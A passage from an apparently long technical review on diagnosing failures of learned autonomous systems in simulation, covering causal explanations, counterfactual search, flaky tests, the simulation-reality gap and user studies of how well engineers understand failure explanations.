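| Random changes, model tree | 55% | 86% | 89% |
| Random changes, random forest | 46% | 89% | 89% |
| Genetic search, model tree | 36% | 71% | 73% |

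The combination that repaired the most failures also made the most unnecessary changes. Random search repaired fewer, but typically by altering a single setting, so it is easier to tell from its repairs what mattered. The "changes needed" figures can overstate how many changes were necessary, because the check undoes all the changes to one input signal together and cannot detect a useless throttle change made alongside a useful one. In a system with only one input signal, undoing the changes restores the failing test, so the score is always perfect.

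DeCaF's final rule is a very local region description, because it summarises at most seven successful changes to one failing test. Ghazal and colleagues measured its precision by varying only the settings that DeCaF had changed in that test. With the most successful combination, 29% of the tests that satisfied the rule still failed.

A change that prevents a failure may also leave its mechanism unclear. Shin and Pennada (2024), in *Towards Simplification of Failure Scenarios for Machine Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe a simulated collision that disappeared when they switched the weather from clear to rainy. Removing only the roadside buildings made no difference. The weather therefore mattered in that run, but rain could have changed what the car perceived or how it moved, and changing the weather is not a practical fix.

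### When removing one cause changes nothing

Changing one condition at a time relies on a simple idea, usually credited to the philosopher David Lewis, that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Elimelech and colleagues give two standard examples in which this test fails. In the first, two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and either match would have started the fire. Removing just one match would not have prevented the fire, so by this test neither caused it. In the second, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but without her throw, Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

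In TaxiNet's failure, the shadow and the intersection may each have been enough to send the aircraft off the runway. If so, an investigator who removed them one at a time would see the failure both times and wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

Actual causality is a theory of the causes of particular past events that handles such cases. In the version used for these systems, a set of conditions is an actual cause of a failure if three things are true:

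- the conditions were present and the failure happened
- changing those conditions, and nothing else, would have changed the outcome
- no smaller part of the set would have been enough

The two matches together are an actual cause of the fire, and each match is part of that cause. A condition's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest actual cause that contains it, so each match has a degree of 1/2. A match that started a fire alone would have a degree of 1.

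Elimelech and colleagues apply the theory to a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. The obstacles are the candidate causes, and an intervention consists of removing some of them and rerunning the simulation. The shape of the track stays fixed, so every explanation implicitly includes it. Obstacles that the car never observed before the crash cannot be part of an explanation.

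The researchers also had to decide what counts as the same failure. Removing an obstacle may prevent one crash but lead to another, so they treat crashes into different obstacles as different outcomes. By the same reasoning, Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle breaking, because without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, which counts as a different outcome.

### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

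Let *N* be all the obstacles in the original run and *r*(*S*) the outcome when only the obstacles in *S* are on the track. A sufficient explanation is a set *S* that reproduces the crash by itself:

*r*(*S*) = *r*(*N*)

A necessary explanation is a set *S* whose removal changes the outcome:

*r*(*N* without *S*) ≠ *r*(*N*)

In both cases, no smaller part of *S* may do the same. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, argue that engineers need sufficient explanations to reproduce a failure and necessary ones to avoid it. In one of their example crashes, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were sufficient, and so were 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone did not prevent the crash, because the other set remained. Removing 1 and 3 together did prevent it, although those two obstacles could not cause the crash by themselves.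 Removing obstacle 6, which the car hit, would also prevent the crash, but that is too obvious to be useful.

A sufficient explanation would also distinguish the "both" and "either" systems, which had identical Shapley values, because it would contain two parameters for the first and one for the second.

The terms "sufficient" and "necessary" suggest somewhat stronger guarantees than their definitions provide. A sufficient set reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, but other obstacles could still prevent it. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows a crash whose only sufficient explanation is obstacles 7, 8 and 9, yet removing obstacle 0 or obstacle 5 avoids it with those three still in place. An engineer who builds new tests around a sufficient set therefore has to run them to see whether they fail.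 Removing the obstacles in a necessary explanation guarantees only that this particular crash would not have happened, and the car might hit something else.

Finding either kind of explanation exactly requires searching over sets of obstacles, and 15 obstacles have 32,768 subsets. Elimelech and colleagues shorten the search by removing random groups of obstacles to estimate each one's responsibility. They then put obstacles back on an empty track, the most responsible first, until the original crash returns. Finally, they look for a smaller set among the obstacles they put back. They tested this on 32 crashes in the simulator LiteRacer. The table shows medians, and the guided search used 200 random removals.

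| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the explanation | Runs, exhaustive search | Runs, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search helped only on the more crowded tracks. Its explanations were as small as the exhaustive search's in every group. Without the final step, which looks for a smaller set of obstacles, it needed only about 206 runs, but its explanations grew to between 5 and 7.5 obstacles.

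Responsibility is a blunt guide when many obstacles tie. In the crash with obstacles 7, 8 and 9, five obstacles had a responsibility of 1, since removing any of them was enough. The paper on continuous inputs therefore moves obstacles instead of deleting them and replaces the size of the cause with the distance *d* of the closest change that alters the outcome:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + *d*)

This gave obstacles 7, 8 and 9 scores of 0.55, 0.90 and 0.66, compared with 0.36 and 0.38 for obstacles 0 and 5. Searches guided by distance consistently needed fewer runs than searches guided by the older score. The comparison covered 15 kinds of track in LiteRacer and a second simulator, MetaDrive, with 100 crashes on each.

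Yaacov and colleagues tested the search for necessary explanations in the same two simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles. The guided search needed fewer runs than an exhaustive one in every setting, but the difference varied widely. On a wide LiteRacer track with 15 obstacles, it needed 52 runs on average instead of 161, and on a curved MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles, it needed 324 instead of 340.

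They then used the explanations to look for counterfactuals. With 400 simulator runs per crash, their method uses a third of the runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared it with random changes and with DeCaF's most successful combination. In LiteRacer, their method and random changes always found a way to avoid the crash, while DeCaF sometimes failed. In MetaDrive, which was harder, their method succeeded most often. Where all three methods worked, their method made the smallest changes in 74 of 75 settings. On one narrow track with 19 obstacles, its average distance was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random changes.

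The comparison is good evidence that finding the relevant obstacles first leads to smaller changes. It is a less complete test of DeCaF because it measured one crash at a time, while DeCaF's predictor can be used for many failures once trained.

Crashes into the same obstacle can happen in different ways. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) try to vary a failing driving test while keeping the interaction that led to the failure. A language model proposes an account of that interaction from the recorded run, and people judge whether the interaction recurs in new runs. The method preserved the interaction more often than a language model working without such an account, but the difference of 6.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. When borderline cases were also counted, the difference was 10.6 points and significant. The account is a hypothesis, and a new test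 that fails in the same way supports it but does not rule out others.

All these explanations concern the system's surroundings, so an engineer who learns that obstacles 1 and 3 mattered still does not know what is wrong with the network that steered between them. Shaw and colleagues treat simplifying the scene and locating the fault inside the system as separate debugging problems. A tool they review, ROCAS, attempts both. It finds the road user that triggered an accident, then reruns the scene with changes to find which module's output first departed from a reference run. Fremont and colleagues did something similar by hand when they fed TaxiNet's controller the true positions. Both approaches require a system made of modules, because a single network that turns camera images directly into steering has no messages between modules to replace.

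### When the same test does not always fail

The causal papers assume that a run depends only on its surroundings, so the same test always gives the same result. In many simulators, repeating a test can give a different result. If a test fails in 70% of runs, a change that has no effect will appear to fix it in 30% of single replays.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) addresses the problem for delta debugging, a standard way of shortening a failing test. The original method splits the test into parts, then runs each part alone and the test with each part removed. If a smaller version still fails, the method keeps it and repeats the process. If none fails, it splits the test more finely. It stops when removing any single element would make the failure disappear. The result resembles a sufficient explanation but is weaker,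 because removing two elements together might still preserve the failure.

One unlucky run can make this process reject a correct shortening. If each correct shortening reproduces the failure in 60% of runs, the chance of accepting five of them based on a single run each is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

Valle and colleagues therefore run each candidate 30 times. They group the failures in the original runs by similarity and choose the most common group. They accept a shorter test if it produces that kind of failure about as often as the original and the failures have similar characteristics, using statistical tests to judge both. Finding no significant difference in 30 runs doesn't show that there is none, so some decisions will still be wrong. A faster version runs each candidate once, moves on if the result looks like the original failure, and saves the 30 runs for doubtful cases and the final answer.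 If the final answer does not hold up, the faster version goes back to an earlier one.

The method was tested on software that assigns elevators to passengers and on a small rover steered by a neural network. The elevator software makes random choices, while the rover's runs differ mainly because of the simulator, image processing and communication delays. The elevator tests covered a full day with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers. The faster version had a lower median time in all nine tests, but the difference was statistically significant in only three.

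The shortened tests also reproduced the failures more reliably than the originals. The median reproduction rate was 100% on two of the rover's three circuits and above 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues suggest that a long run gives random variation more chances to alter what happens before the failure. Some of the improvement probably comes from the method itself, which rejects shorter tests that fail less often.

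A failure that happens every time is much easier to study. But the rover's tests are shortened only by starting them later on the circuit. A test that begins four points before the rover leaves its lane shows where the failure occurs, but not whether a sharp bend or a change in speed at that place caused it.

### The cost of explaining one failure

These methods need many simulator runs because they check each answer by intervention. The table multiplies the number of runs in each experiment by three minutes, the time per run for the runway tracker.

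| Method | Runs per failure | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|
| Guided search for a sufficient explanation, 15 obstacles | 399 (median) | 20 hours |
| Guided search for a necessary explanation, 19 obstacles | 110 to 2,305 (averages for different tracks) | 5.5 hours to 4.8 days |
| DeCaF, training data shared among failures | Up to 500 | Up to 25 hours |

The figure for DeCaF is calculated from its training data, which consisted of 670 tests, 402 of them failures. Each test was the only one kept from a search of up to 300 simulations, so collecting the data took at most 201,000 runs, or 500 per failure, before any replays.

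Engineers need many runs to build a surrogate of the whole system, but they build it only once. The 6,000 runs that He used for the F-15 controller would be enough for about 15 explanations at 399 runs each. To explain more failures than that, engineers need fewer runs if they use a surrogate to predict which change would avoid each failure and then check the prediction with a few runs. If results vary and every run in the guided search has to be repeated 30 times, a single explanation takes almost 12,000 runs, or 25 days, and the surrogate takes fewer runs even for one failure.

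However, a surrogate can explain a failure only in terms of the features it takes as input. One trained on the number of obstacles and the width of the track could not identify which obstacle mattered in a particular crash. Shin and Pennada propose training surrogates to predict whether a simplified version of one failing scene would still fail. Such a surrogate could rank thousands of subsets of the scene in seconds, but it would apply only to that scene, so it would have to be trained with few runs.

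### From the simulator to the real system

An intervention in a simulator identifies a cause of the simulated failure. It identifies a cause of the real failure only if the simulator responds to the change as the real world would. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that differences between simulation and reality can change whether an individual test passes. A causal claim depends on at least two test results, one with the suspected cause and one without, and a simulator could get the first right and the second wrong.

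Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test autonomous vehicles, named lighting and shadows among the effects that are costly or difficult to simulate faithfully. Fremont and colleagues switched off the simulated shadows and showed that they had caused TaxiNet's simulated afternoon failures. Real shadows might cause fewer failures, for example if their edges are softer, or they might cause more.

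There is particular reason to doubt simulated passes. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) compares the effects of the same disturbances in simulation and on a physical robot. Simulation predicted 67% of the disturbances that made the real robot fail, which implies 58 of 86, and missed the other 28. A counterfactual is a claim that the changed run would pass, so one checked only in simulation relies on the kind of result that was wrong in those 28 cases.

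Running the test in other simulators gives a partial check. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as a true defect only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. Engineers could likewise require a repair to work in all three. This would catch a repair that depends on the quirks of one simulator, but not one that fails in reality because of an effect all three leave out.

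Measurements on the real system can expose errors that simulation alone cannot. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) uses simulation to choose the safest conditions for real trials, then compares simulated and real results under matched conditions. The comparison uncovered a defect in how the simulator related a vehicle's sideways acceleration to its roll, which neither the simulated nor the real data showed alone. On a real vehicle, more sideways acceleration produces more roll. Explanations of failures depend on relations like this one.

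For TaxiNet, a matched check would involve taxiing a real aircraft on a clear afternoon and again at the same hour under cloud, with a pilot ready to take over. If the aircraft drifted off the line only on the clear run, the shadow would be a more likely cause. This comparison would still isolate the shadow's effect less well than the simulated one, because cloud dims the whole scene as well as removing the shadow.

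## Whether people understand and can use these explanations

Researchers often call their explanations easy to understand, as with SYSAI's maps and Corso and Kochenderfer's crash formulas, but they rarely test this on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7%) did so. Their search relied on words in titles and abstracts, so it probably missed some of these studies, but even if it missed nine out of ten, the share would be only 7%. Researchers who skip the test often assume that an explanation is easy to understand because it is short or in ordinary language.

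### Judging what a rule allows

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested people's understanding of signal temporal logic, the notation that Corso and Kochenderfer use. As a simple case, they quote a formula from earlier work that has only three conditions. If *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then *v* must stay at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490. Otherwise, *y* must drop below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491. A reader can understand each condition and still have little idea which movements the formula permits.

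The experiment used a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to get a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players. The 62 participants each judged 30 cases, which paired a map with a rule that restricted the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. If not, they had to say whether the rule allowed a loss or was impossible to obey. Some rules appeared as formulas, some as near-English text with one condition per line, and some as decision trees.

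Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Half the rules were valid, so a person who called every rule valid would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to prefer the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the three formats. Rule length also made no significant difference, but the longest rule had only 49 symbols, so the experiment provides little evidence about long rules.

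Participants tended to err by approving rules. They usually recognised valid rules but missed most of the cases where a rule allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. The thirteen participants who were familiar with formal logic scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. These results are another reason to be cautious about the network engineer's approval of all seven of Jodat and colleagues' router rules.

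Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve accuracy by making people work through examples. In their simpler game, a robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to an opponent, and participants could only answer "valid" or "invalid" for each rule. Two of the three groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed a rule before calling it valid, or one losing path that obeyed it before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the rule.

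| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rule only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

Of the 55 participants, the analysis excluded eight who gave up and four who took part only to think aloud. Overall accuracy was 65%, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so participants scored 15 points above guessing on average. In the earlier experiment, the average of 45% was 12 points above guessing.

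In the unchecked group, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to illustrate. Paths that followed the rule didn't always help either. When a rule was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that followed it than participants who answered correctly. They had presumably found winning paths and taken them as proof that the rule was valid. Even if someone had picked the three paths at random, three wins would rule out only a failure rate above 63%, at 95% confidence.

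### Approving a rule, predicting a model and diagnosing a failure

Participants in both experiments had to foresee everything a rule allowed. An engineer who approves a monitor condition or a set of operating limits has a similar task, because approval is a mistake if even one dangerous case satisfies the rule. The engineer also has to catch errors like the one in He and Schumann's switching rule, where the written description names the wrong network.

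Diagnosis starts from runs that have already failed. The simulator can execute the runs that a rule allows, so the engineer doesn't have to imagine them all. The hard part is thinking of a mechanism that would cause failures under the rule's conditions and not under others. For TaxiNet, this meant working out that failures on clear afternoons could come from the aircraft's shadow. The accuracy figures of 45% and 65% therefore don't measure how often engineers would find the cause of a failure.

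Checking whether one particular run satisfies a formula is easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people trained in logic made this check, and found that they were mostly right. But one of the three groups was not reliably right about runs that violated the formula.

Experiments that compare rules with feature attribution usually measure how well people can predict a model's output. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted how a neural network would classify wines and mushrooms. Some participants saw a decision tree, some saw a weight for each attribute, and others saw both. Weights helped more with the wines, where the effects of the attributes were roughly additive, and trees helped more with the mushrooms, where the effects were not.

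Participants also found the trees harder to use from memory than when they could see them, which matters for an operator who has to remember operating limits. They did worse when asked to change an attribute so that the answer would flip, a task that is closer to repair than prediction is.

Earlier comparisons disagree about LIME. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) found that on records of people's incomes, LIME improved predictions by 11 percentage points, while the rule-based tool Anchors improved them by 5, which was not statistically significant. *MaNtLE*, a 2023 paper on generated explanations, used the same kind of records and found that LIME did worst. With LIME, predictions improved in 15% of cases and got worse in 38%. The figures were 19% and 31% with Anchors, and 46% and 19% with generated sentences. Hase and Bansal had trained their participants and screened out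 those who misunderstood the method, which may explain part of the difference.

People's preferences among explanations don't reliably show which ones they can understand and use. Hase and Bansal found no sign that participants' ratings predicted how much an explanation helped them. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 participants ranked decision trees below both language and feature-importance maps. They made fewer consecutive mistakes with the trees but took longer. Developers of debugging tools still rely on preferences. In the *HiBug2* (2025) user study, four practitioners compared the new tool with its predecessor, and all four chose the new one on every criterion, but their choices don't show whether they had understood any errors correctly.

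### Guessing where a network fails

Slice discovery algorithms sort a network's errors into groups of similar images, called slices. People must then work out what the images in each slice have in common. HUDD and SAFE do much the same. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) checked whether people's conclusions were true.

The network in their study detected objects such as giraffes, skis and broccoli in photographs. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 images, with the network's errors marked, and described in words where they thought it underperformed. The researchers then gathered up to 40 new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object. For 44 of the 180 descriptions,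 they could not find enough images to judge.

Students who saw randomly chosen errors were right 35% of the time. They were right 49% of the time when an algorithm called PlaneSpot grouped the errors, and 73% when another, called Domino, grouped them. Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Its score may be slightly inflated, because Domino groups images with CLIP, and the researchers also used CLIP to find the images for checking the descriptions.

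Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a group, 60% were correct, about the same as for all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues think a description can fit a group well and still be wrong because the algorithms look for errors. If a group contains mostly misread pictures of giraffes behind trees, a student will reasonably conclude that the trees cause the errors, but the network may recognise most other giraffes behind trees. The same problem arose with the robot and the glass doors.

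People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, such as one showing broccoli on pizza. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. If a team bases its new training data on one person's description, it may collect the wrong pictures. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should let people test a description immediately and show them images that contradict it.

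### Names for learned features

Readers will probably agree on what "after 2 p.m." means, but an equally short region description can use features that nobody can name. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) train small decision trees to predict an image classifier's errors. The trees use features from inside a second network, which was trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. One of their rules selects photographs of purses where feature 1456 is below 0.3641. The classifier misreads 42% of these photographs, compared with 31% of all purse photographs, and they account for 64% of its errors on purses.

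An engineer can do little with a rule about feature 1456 until someone works out that the feature responds to buckles. The engineer can then tell from the rule that the classifier has more trouble with purses that have no visible buckle, and knows which pictures to collect.

Singla and colleagues tested whether people could name such features by showing 1,200 of them to 312 online workers and collecting 5,971 answers. For each feature, workers saw the images that activated it most strongly, heatmaps of those images, and versions altered to strengthen the feature. They described the feature and rated how easy this was and how confident they felt. Both average ratings were above the middle of the scale for more than 800 features.

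The ratings measure how confident workers felt, and nobody checked whether the names they gave were right. The descriptions in the paper's appendix are less encouraging. Workers had found a feature related to scuba divers easy to describe, but they wrote "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". The appendix also scores how close in meaning the answers were, with 1 for identical. For the longer descriptions, the average score is 0.42 for both the five easy examples and the five difficult ones. Ten examples are too few for a firm conclusion, but in these cases workers did not agree more about features that seemed easy to describe.

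Singla and colleagues also interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft, who each examined two sets of errors. Ten could describe the features in both sets. The other four had trouble with one set, in some cases because a feature combined two things, such as sky and wires. The practitioners noticed several suspicious features, including one for seat belts that seemed to respond to hair. They most often proposed collecting more data, but the study didn't test whether this would have helped.

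### Experiments with working developers

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether practising engineers find the cause of the same faults, or repair them, more often or more quickly with region descriptions than with feature attributions. The closest studies cover parts of this question.

*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that names the faulty component and the likely cause when a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fault. To test whether the diagnosis helps people choose the right repair, the study asked 21 developers, nine of them industry practitioners, to each choose repairs for four real faults. They saw only the usual logs and results for two of the faults, and also saw the tool's diagnosis for the other two. They chose correctly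 83% of the time with the diagnosis, compared with 57% without it.

For three of the four faults, the tool had identified the right component but the wrong cause. Developers still chose the correct repair for these faults in 26 of 33 attempts (79%) with the diagnosis, compared with 16 of 30 (53%) without it. Knowing where to look seems to have been enough for many of them. Region descriptions also give a location without a cause, but they may help less, because a time of day is much further from the repair than a program component is. The study was also small, and Jahan and colleagues treat the difference as an estimate and report no test of significance.

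Knowing where a fault is doesn't always lead people to a valid repair. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026) tested error messages for a tool in which users connect generative AI models into workflows. With the messages, participants located the fault in 87.5% of attempts on faulty workflows, up from 35%, but chose a valid repair in only 62.5%, up from 30%. The study also included four workflows without faults to test whether participants would leave them alone.

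For *VISLIX* (2025), six practitioners who work on driver assistance and autonomous driving examined groups of errors with descriptions written by language models. They generally accepted the descriptions but added causes that the software had missed. In one group, the supposed errors were cars that the network had correctly found and the person labelling the pictures had overlooked. The researchers then retrained a person detector with extra weight on eight groups that the practitioners had saved. Its score on a standard 0-to-1 scale rose from 0.754 to as much as 0.788, while the same amount of further training on the original data lowered it to 0.727. The groups were evidently useful for choosing data, but no practitioners worked without the descriptions, so the study can't show how much the descriptions contributed.

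### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would plant known faults in a learned system, assign engineers at random to different explanations, and count how many faults they repair. The runway tracker would be a suitable system because it has a camera, a neural network, a handwritten controller and a simulator. The researchers could prepare five versions:

| What is wrong | Correct response |
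|---|---|
| The training data has no afternoon pictures | Add some |
| In the training pictures, a tyre mark appears whenever the aircraft is left of the line | Add pictures that break this link |
| The position labels are wrong for one stretch of runway | Correct the labels |
| The controller steers too weakly at large angles | Correct the code |
| Nothing, but some tests start too far from the line for any aircraft to reach it in time | Change the tests and leave the system alone |

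Every engineer would receive all five versions in random order, along with the same passing and failing runs, camera pictures, code and simulator access. One group would get no explanation. A second would get short rules for the failing conditions, with their precision and coverage measured on fresh runs. A third would get heatmaps of the camera pictures and Shapley values for the test parameters. Existing tools should produce these explanations, and their mistakes should be left in, because hand-made explanations would show only how well a perfect tool might work.

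A trial with only one kind of fault would largely decide in advance whether rules or heatmaps did better. Rules could point directly to three of the faults, because the time of day, the position on the runway and the aircraft's angle are all test parameters. No parameter describes the tyre mark, so a heatmap has a better chance of revealing that fault.

Engineers would submit a change to the code, labels, tests or training data, and the researchers would retrain the network where necessary. Every engineer would have the same limit on new pictures, because Fremont and colleagues repaired TaxiNet's afternoon failures using varied data, without a diagnosis. The researchers would then test each change in 200 new runs, half under the conditions that used to cause failures and half under other conditions. A change would count as a repair only if it did about as well as the researchers' own repair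 under the conditions that used to cause failures, without causing more failures under the others. Forbidding afternoon operation would also stop the afternoon failures, but the researchers should record that separately as a restriction.

Such a trial needs far more people than the studies above. Suppose engineers with one kind of explanation repair 40% of the faults and those with another repair 60%. Each group then needs about 94 independent attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Four attempts by the same engineer are not independent, because some engineers are better than others. If the correlation between an engineer's attempts is a modest 0.2, each group needs about 150 attempts. That requires 38 engineers per group, or 114 across three groups. Detecting a difference of only ten points would take about four times as many. Checking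 the repairs is more manageable, since 200 three-minute runs for each of the 456 attempts would take 20 computers less than ten days.

Before changing anything, each engineer should write down the suspected cause and predict one change to the test that would make the failure disappear. The researchers can check this prediction in the simulator, and people who don't know which explanation the engineer saw can score the written cause. Otherwise, an engineer who wrongly blames glare, adds afternoon pictures and happens to fix the system would count as much toward the repair rate as one who found the real cause.
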